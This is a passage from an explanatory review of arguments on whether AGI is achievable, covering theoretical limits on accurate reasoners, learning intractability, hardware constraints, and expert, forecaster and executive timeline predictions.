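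Even if the argument were sound, it would apply only to machines equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that human thought may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine can carry out. If so, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California use Gödel's method for a narrower purpose than showing that people can outdo every machine. They consider systems that either answer a question or output "don't know", and prove that no such system can have all of the following properties.

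- It is accurate: it never gives a false answer, although it may decline to answer. If it works partly by chance, the probability of a false answer must be exactly zero.
- Some group of people trusts it, which means that each of them assumes it is accurate. Their trust may rest on a proof or on tests, and it may be mistaken.
- It reasons at human level: whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a particular problem, the system also solves that problem with some probability above zero.

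Their main example is the task of checking whether a computer program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. In the simplest version of the proof, the AI system, A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Someone writes a short program, D, that runs A to check whether D is well-behaved. D loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

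| A's answer about D | What D then does | Outcome for A |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-behaved" | Runs forever | A has given a false answer |
| "Not well-behaved" | Stops at once | A has given a false answer |
| "Don't know" | Stops at once | A has said nothing false, but has not solved the problem |

An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know". D then stops, so D is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A never to give false answers can work out in a few lines, without running anything, that A will not call D well-behaved and that D will therefore stop. That person has solved a problem that A cannot, so A does not reason at human level as Panigrahy and Sharan define it.

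The full proof also covers systems that use chance or may run forever. For these systems, the program receives a written record of a run of A as part of its input, instead of calling A. It then checks that A could have taken every step in the record, and this check always finishes in a finite time.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to questions with a deadline. Suppose someone writes a program that stops if A says it won't stop within T steps, and otherwise loops forever. If A gave that answer with more than a few steps to spare, the program would stop before the deadline and A would be wrong. So A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps, which could mean a trillion steps for a question that a trusting human can settle with a proof of fixed length. They get the same result for finding routes through very large networks by translating each state of a program into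 a point on a map.

The human's advantage depends entirely on assuming that A is accurate. Without that assumption, a person can prove only that *if* A is accurate, D stops, and A can prove that too without contradicting itself. Lucas and Penrose had the same problem. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid it by including the assumption in the theorem, which weakens their conclusion.

A person can be caught in the same way. A colleague who never says anything false cannot answer the question "Will you answer no to this question?", because both "yes" and "no" would be false. Anyone else who trusts the colleague knows that the right answer is "no". The limit applies only to the reasoner being questioned, so a second AI system that assumed A was accurate could solve D as easily as a human could. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that engineers could train a successor to A that handles D, but someone could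 then write a new D for the successor.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning is also far stricter than most definitions of AGI. It requires success on every problem that any human can provably solve, a standard that no individual human meets. A system could reach DeepMind's Competent level, which requires the performance of a median skilled adult on most tasks, while failing every puzzle built from its own code. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results describe the worst case and that a system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

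### What changes if the system may be wrong

Present AI systems make false statements, so they are not accurate in this sense, and the theorem does not rule out human-level reasoning in such systems. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that can make some errors. This version requires a form of calibration instead of accuracy. If the system answers "halts" with probability p, the program's true probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". They show that for any system that meets this condition and always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

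The proof again uses a program designed to make the system fail. The program consults the system repeatedly to estimate how likely the system is to give a certain answer, then acts to make that answer a bad estimate.

This condition is more demanding than calibration in the usual sense. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, but Panigrahy and Sharan's condition has to hold for each program separately. If a deterministic program runs forever, the system may wrongly answer "halts" at most a quarter of the time. A system that is right about nearly every program but confidently wrong about a few, as people often are, breaks the condition, so their theorem does not restrict it.

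If a machine never made a false claim and people knew this, it would have to decline some questions that those people could answer. This result bears more on what users could expect of AGI than on whether AGI can exist.

### Whether learning to act like a human takes too long

A different kind of proof concerns how long training would take. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, which would make a human-level machine possible in principle, but they argue that nobody can produce one in practice by learning from data, because the learning problem is intractable.

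They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and can use any method of machine learning, including those that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b that a human might show in it, drawn from a distribution 𝒟 of human behaviour. Each situation is a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how complex the situations are. From these samples, Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

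Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a guess succeeds 1% of the time, and A has to beat 1% by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with a probability δ(n) that meets the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made these requirements very weak, because if even a barely human-like program is out of reach, a fully human-like one must be too.

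The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, whose intractability follows from a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara. The solver receives examples, each a string of bits followed by one more bit, and is guaranteed that one of two cases holds. Either some short, fast program predicts the last bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which case holds, and this is hard even though the two cases are so far apart.

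Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method M. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give M the examples, with the strings as situations and the last bits as behaviours.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

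When a perfect program exists, M will with high probability find one that does better than chance within a reasonable number of tries, but when none exists, nothing M returns can beat chance by a noticeable margin. M would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

They conclude that any attempt to handle situations as complex as those people face will use an astronomical amount of time and data, and that systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that look human in loose tests and fail strict ones. They say the same of single abilities such as language or reasoning, because these also operate on an unlimited range of situations. They mainly dispute the claim that AGI is inevitable and near. But if they were right, the problem would still be intractable after those few decades,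 so training on human data would never produce AGI.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto accepts the logic of the reduction but denies that it concerns human behaviour. Guerzhoy points out that the symbol 𝒟 changes meaning partway through. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour, but when they use M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, they feed it examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn very well from human behaviour and fail completely on those other examples, in which case step 1 of the procedure above would not work.

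The proof holds if M has to handle every such source. But the theorem then means only that no efficient method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known roughly that since the 1980s, and nobody expects AGI to learn every such pattern.

Guerzhoy argues that the proof is flawed by applying it to another task, replacing situations with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and behaviours with the labels. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to classify ImageNet photographs should be intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would apply equally to the trivial task of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a 255-point scale.

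The structure of the data makes these tasks easy, or at least possible. Human behaviour has structure too. Chess players make legal moves, for instance, and people rarely produce strings of meaningless symbols. Cryptographers have designed functions whose outputs no efficient method can learn to predict, but van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that anything similar is common in human behaviour.

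This also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia has an easier job than real engineers. Perfect data make the job easier, but having to cope with every possible source of data may make it much harder. The theorem therefore sets no lower limit on how hard the real task is.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, cautions more generally that results in complexity theory mostly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit, and rarely determine how hard a particular, finite problem is. A delivery company cannot expect a fast, exact method for planning every possible set of routes, but it can still plan tomorrow's routes well enough.

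Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, because people can follow any recipe with pen and paper and so their behaviour might include the results of any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people really carry out arbitrary algorithms, and adds that much depends on what the data include. Learning may be much easier if the data include the written working, but without it the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, neither a machine nor another human could predict what a person will write in a cipher with a secret random key if the key is not in the data.

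A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had a design that suited images, so it did not have to search through all possible programs. There may be no suitable bias for human-level intelligence, or nobody may find one. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown otherwise, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

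Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. Proofs of intractability usually assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that computers cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or an almost impossibly unlikely event happened here. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP.

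Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution did not learn from a record of human behaviour, so its success does not show that their particular problem is easy. That is fair, but it narrows their result further, because the result would then not rule out giving a machine a good starting design, by artificial evolution or otherwise, before it learns from data. Children seem to learn in roughly this way, with an inherited brain and a limited number of examples.

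### Chips, memory and money

Engineers could also fail to reach AGI because the necessary computing costs too much. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers argues from the "physical reality of computation", which he thinks most discussion of AGI leaves out. Dettmers works at the research institute Ai2 and is known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware. He does not dismiss AI in general. A month later, in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he presented a family of open coding agents that he and his colleagues had just released.

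His core claim is that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run large models, will no longer improve meaningfully. The main obstacle is moving data from memory to the chip's processing units, which often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic itself. Faster arithmetic does not help when the processing units are waiting for data. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after the computer design that keeps memory and processor apart.

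Some past gains also cannot be repeated for long. Engineers have sped up AI chips by storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Each halving roughly doubles how many numbers a chip can move per second, but at most two more halvings are possible after 4 bits. Linking more chips together has limits too, because signals cannot travel faster than light and chips in a large cluster spend time waiting for one another.

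The economic side of the argument is about diminishing returns. In many experiments a model's error falls roughly as a power of the computing power C used to train it:

error ∝ C^(−α), where α is a small positive number.

If α is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much computing power. If the first model cost $100 million to train, a model with half its error would cost about $100 billion, and halving the error again would cost about $100 trillion, close to the annual output of the world economy. Costs rise more slowly than this while chips are getting cheaper. If chips stop getting cheaper and nothing else changes, further improvement becomes unaffordable after a few halvings.

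Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied the same month in an essay titled "Yes, AGI Can Happen". According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers are wasting most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Training typically uses about 20% of what the chips could deliver, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He thinks that better software, and designing chips and software together, could bring another tenfold improvement.

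The two men debated these essays in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 FirstMark podcast episode. Fu added that models lag behind hardware, since a released model reflects the chips its developers had while training it. Some of the benefit of chips that companies have already bought has therefore yet to appear.

Fu's figures do show that a halt in chip design would not immediately halt progress. But raising 20% to 100%, which nobody manages in practice, would give only a factor of five. If Dettmers is right about chips, that gain would sustain progress for several years at most, unless further gains come from somewhere else.

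### Getting more from the same computing power

It can also come from better algorithms. The useful computing power behind a model is a product of several factors:

effective computing power = money spent × operations per dollar × share of operations used × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation newer methods need to reach the same result. Dettmers expects operations per dollar to stall, and Fu expects the share of operations used to rise. If those two factors and the budget stayed fixed while algorithmic efficiency tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), effective computing power would still grow 243-fold in five years.

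How much a halt in hardware progress would matter therefore depends largely on how fast algorithms improve. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips, so a lasting halt would probably slow progress on algorithms too and delay AGI.

Dettmers's argument would show that AGI will never be achieved only if someone proved that every factor in the product will level off, and that the level is too low for AGI. Nobody can yet show that the level is too low, because nobody knows how much computation AGI needs. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on very little power. It is unknown whether digital chips can come near that efficiency, but Dettmers's objections to GPUs would not automatically apply to hardware that keeps memory and processing in the same place, as the brain largely does.

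## What surveys of researchers and forecasters found

No proof or physical limit has settled whether AGI is possible, so many people rely on the judgement of experts. Several organizations have collected forecasts from AI researchers and experienced forecasters, and the median dates they report for some form of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the future, but much of it comes from how the organizations worded their questions.

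### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the latest round, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. In October 2023, 2,778 of them, or 15%, answered at least one question. AI Impacts offered each researcher $50, after a pilot study in which payment raised the response rate.

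Of these, 1,714 gave dates for HLMI, which covers every task, and another 774 gave dates for FAOL, which covers every occupation. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
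| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Wider recruitment in the 2023 survey, which drew on six venues instead of two, does not explain the thirteen-year shift. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers from the two original venues gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

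These results are dated because the respondents had seen none of today's models. They gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, which is now close. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it produced publishable theorems or solved a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result concerns what researchers want and gives no date for AGI.

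### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

In all three rounds, respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI because an occupation is made up of tasks. FAOL's wording is also slightly easier to satisfy, since it requires only that suitable machines "could be built".

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents probably held similar views and gave different answers because the questions differed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers no firm explanation but points out two differences between the questions.

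The first explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. This could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-analyses the 2023 answers and lists the year in which each average curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. The FAOL curve reaches 20% only in 2051, when the HLMI curve has already passed 50%. If the possibility of disruption explained the whole gap, the chance of no disruption could be at most 20/50, or 40%. Respondents would then have to believe there was at least a 60% chance that a war, a collapse or something similar would derail science by the middle of the century, and few AI researchers are likely to be that pessimistic.

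The second difference is that people in the FAOL group first answered questions about particular occupations. They gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when a machine could do it. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the FAOL question, while someone asked about "every task" in the abstract might never think of one. If this explains the gap, the FAOL answers are better considered in one respect, although thinking about a single difficult occupation may also have made their dates too late.

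Respondents may also have misread the question. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's instructions excluded deployment. Busy respondents could easily have made the same mistake, and they would then have added decades to their forecasts for companies to buy the machines and governments to allow them.

Adamczewski combines the two questions, arguing that they ask about nearly the same thing. In the combined results, the median respondent gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski also found evidence that people had cited the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more widely than the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which made researchers as a group look more confident of early AGI than their answers justify. Combining the questions corrects that bias, but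 there is no reason to think the truth lies halfway between two inconsistent answers.

Opinions behind the combined figures also vary widely. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On FAOL alone, the answers for 2100 form large clusters near zero and near certainty, so their average represents almost no one's view.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

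AI Impacts also varied the form of each question. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. If people had fixed beliefs about the future, both methods would produce the same curve of probability over time.

The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years in the first group, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the second. The typical person in the first group therefore gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the typical person in the second gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. In the fitted curves, the time to a 50% chance was 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The same pattern appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

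As a third method, AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, instead of asking for a date. Projecting that rate forward without acceleration gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years in the main HLMI forecast and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

Effects of this size make any single date from these surveys hard to trust, but they distort comparisons over time less. AI Impacts also used both forms of the question in 2022. Even the longer 2023 forecast, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37, so researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner.

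### A verdict on scaling, and what headlines made of it

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. AAAI asked them about methods for reaching AGI rather than dates. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

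The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If a similar share chose the AGI questions, about 150 to 260 people answered them. The AAAI chapter on embodied AI says that such self-selection may bias its results.

The figure is also the share of people who doubt scaling, not the probability that scaling will fail. Someone who gives scaling a 30% chance of success could reasonably tick "unlikely", so a large majority could doubt scaling even if many of them gave it that much of a chance.

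Several news outlets presented this result as a judgement on AGI itself. The headline of Ticong's *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (2025) said that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal", though the article adds that they meant AGI built with existing transformer technology, the type of neural network behind large language models. The headline of Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* called the investment a "dead end", and Gizmodo said the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. By contrast, Fortune (2025) kept to what AAAI had asked, reporting that over three-quarters thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

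The headlines are wrong because a researcher can doubt scaling and still expect AGI. In the earlier formula for P(ever), s is the chance that present methods succeed, and r is the chance that some other method succeeds if they fail. The AAAI question concerns s and gives no information about r. The two views fit together in the AAAI report itself. According to its chapter on embodied AI, nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to doing so.

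In the same survey, 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, as van der Weij noted in a forum post. This result is also easy to misread, because it is a preference about what researchers should work on rather than a forecast. Someone who thought AGI was close and dangerous would have good reason to share that preference.

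Another limit of the survey is that "current approaches" refers to those in use when AAAI's panel did its work, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Part of the dispute over scaling is whether the systems of late 2026 are still scaled-up versions of those approaches.

### LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026

LEAP, the recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, has more recent figures and a more detailed definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP's expert group as 339 people from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. LEAP's organizers asked about AGI in the eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

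*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is compared with human performance in 2025 and may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations, and the footnote sets no limit on cost. The definition in the main text is fuller, so it is safer to use when interpreting the results.

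LEAP's panelists estimated how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Panelists also estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

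| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers therefore suggest a 50% overall chance of AGI by about 2057, later than the median year of 2050. For the overall chance to be 50%, the figure in the middle column has to reach 50/80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065.

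The multiplication is only approximate, because the median chance and the median year may come from different people. Suppose one expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 10% chance of arriving by 2050. A second answers 30% and 50%, and a third 95% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances for 2050 are 8%, 15% and about 86%, so the true median is 15%. Calculating the error in LEAP's case would require the individual answers.

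LEAP's question also concerns what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. A panel might refuse to recognize a system that met the definition, or agree too early because a lesser system impressed it. The forum writer titotal criticized an earlier LEAP question with the same structure, arguing that respondents had probably misread its long, complicated wording. LEAP's team corrected the wording in its document but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings. The team had chosen this form because forecasts about a panel's future verdict can be scored, but titotal recommended asking directly how likely the event is and adding separate questions that can be scored.

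LEAP's standard is lower than HLMI's in most respects, because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. LEAP's experts also answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress, yet their rough date for a 50% chance is about ten years later than the 2047 that AI Impacts found. The two surveys asked different people, and LEAP did not tell its experts to assume that science would continue undisturbed. They also had to allow time for a company to sell the system and for most of a panel to accept it.

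### Forecasts that events are already testing

LEAP's organizers also asked for forecasts that will be testable much sooner. These concerned an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the public said 2037.

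The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, compared with 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey wave opened on April 20. On May 8, while the wave was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had risen in less than three weeks by most of the amount that experts expected by the end of the year.

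The same panelists have also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's organizers asked them to place AI in 2040 on a scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, so a change in the sample cannot explain the rise. The rise was modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

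### The Metaculus forecasts

The earliest dates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and change them at any time. By mid-2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first "general AI system" would be devised, tested and publicly announced. Their median forecast was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, the median forecast from about 1,800 people was September 2027.

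Metaculus decides these questions by fixed tests. According to Longterm Wiki, a general AI must be a single system that can pass a Turing test, show certain robotic abilities, and score highly on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems. A weakly general AI needs roughly the abilities of a typical college graduate. According to The Decoder, its tests include solving the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

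Clear tests make it easier to settle who was right, but according to Longterm Wiki, a machine could pass them and still be unable to do most people's jobs. The robotics requirement, by contrast, could delay a "yes" for a system that already did all desk work better than humans. The Metaculus forecast of 2030 and the LEAP forecast of roughly 2057 are therefore nearly three decades apart partly because the first is for passing a list of tests and the second is for outperforming professionals in every non-physical occupation.

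The Metaculus medians also move a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* records a median for general AI of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Longterm Wiki shows it at April 2033 in February 2026, and a few months later it had fallen to 2030. The Decoder reported that the median for weakly general AI had moved in about a year from October 2042 to January 2026. That date has passed, and the forecasters now expect it in 2027. One missed median is weak evidence against the forecasters, because a median allows a 50% chance of a later date. But since these forecasts can move by two or three years within a few months, they should not be quoted to the month.

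### Who answers

Each method of recruitment favours certain people. AI Impacts invited published researchers, who know how the systems work but may never have thought carefully about when AGI will come. Only 7.6% of its respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America, so the mix of countries affects the result. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and those who join a forecast about AGI are likely to be unusually interested in it.

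Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a few years. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared a range of forecasts with the previous eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. This is a reason to expect short-term milestones earlier than these groups' median forecasts suggest. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a group can underestimate progress on test scores and still be right that the last human abilities will be hard to match.

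Some experts now give dates earlier than any of these medians. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that people in the field say superintelligent AI, a higher bar than AGI, may arrive as soon as 2027. Only a survey could show how many experts hold this view.

### How many say "never"

None of these results includes a direct count of researchers who think AGI will never exist. AI Impacts asked respondents to enter numbers, so anyone who thought full automation would never happen had to enter a very long time or a probability of zero, or skip the question.

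When AI Impacts asked how long it would take for FAOL to become 90% likely, the median answer was 100 years, but the mean was about a million. A few respondents must have entered enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never". At most 15% of those who answered in this form gave more than 500 years for FAOL, and at most 15% gave more than 100 years for HLMI.

In the other form of the question, at least 15% of respondents gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 0% chance within 50years. Someone who expects FAOL in 2150 could give that answer, as could someone who thinks it is impossible.

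AI Impacts produced its main forecast by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers. The cumulative probability of a gamma distribution always rises towards 100% over time, so the method assigns every respondent a 100% probability that human-level AI will eventually be achieved, even those who entered enormous numbers.

LEAP's question comes closer to measuring P(ever), because panelists could estimate the chance of AGI before 2100 without first assuming that it would come. The median expert left 20% for all other outcomes, which include AGI arriving after 2100, a permanent halt to development, a panel never agreeing on whether AGI has arrived, and human-level AGI being impossible to build.

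## What company leaders say about when AGI will arrive

Heads of AI companies predict much earlier dates than the researchers and forecasters in these surveys. LEAP's experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by roughly 2057. In 2026, most executives who named a date chose one before 2030. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI was already here. Only some of these executives explain what they mean by AGI.

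| Speaker | When | Statement | Definition | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | OpenAI will have AGI internally by December | None given | End of 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | December 6, 2026 | Humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" | No measurable threshold | None |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | "We're into the AGI era now" | "Most people's AGI threshold" | 2026, or whenever the next model comes |
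| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 7, 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | None given | 2026 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AI may outsmart any human by the end of the year, and will by 2027 at the latest | Smarter than any single human | 2026 or 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" could be one to two years away, or much further | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | 2027 at the early end |
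| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | AI will do most professional tasks at human level within 12 to 18 months | Most or all professional desk work | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI is two to three years away | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Early 2026 | AGI is not "anywhere close" | None given | None |
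| Arvind Krishna, IBM | December 2025 | Present technology has at most a 1% chance of reaching AGI | None given | None |

Musk, Amodei, Suleyman, Nadella and Krishna all spoke before OpenAI released Astra, and may have changed their minds since.

### Forecasts from outside OpenAI

Hassabis, who recently moved from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind, has quickly shortened his forecast. For a long time he said AGI was at least five to ten years away (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Chinese report on his October interview with the Wall Street Journal, gives his later forecasts. In April 2026 he thought AGI would very likely arrive within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he said two to three. Between June and October, the midpoint of his range therefore moved fourteen months earlier,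 from about June 2030 to about April 2029.

In February he proposed a high standard for AGI, the "Einstein test". Developers would give an AI system only pre-1901 scientific knowledge and see whether it could work out unaided what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Hardly any human could pass, so the test sets a much higher bar than the Competent level that his own company's researchers defined. It would also be hard to run, because the surviving text from before 1901 is a tiny fraction of what today's models learn from.

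On December 3, Hassabis said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AGI might be only a few years off, but that present systems still lack consistency and originality. According to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), he said they still get basic questions wrong and cannot come up with an original idea like the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026, but thinking of a conjecture worth proving is a different skill.

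Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away but could also take considerably longer. He gave no median, and newspapers that quote "one to two years" as his forecast report only the early end of his range. Musk, speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos that same month, set the bar at a machine smarter than any person. That is closer to superintelligence than to human level, and such a machine would exceed all but the highest of the DeepMind levels.

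Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks, and that most of the work people do at a computer would be automated within 12 to 18 months. His bar is only somewhat lower than LEAP's, so the thirty-year gap between his date and that of LEAP's experts must partly reflect disagreement about the speed of progress.

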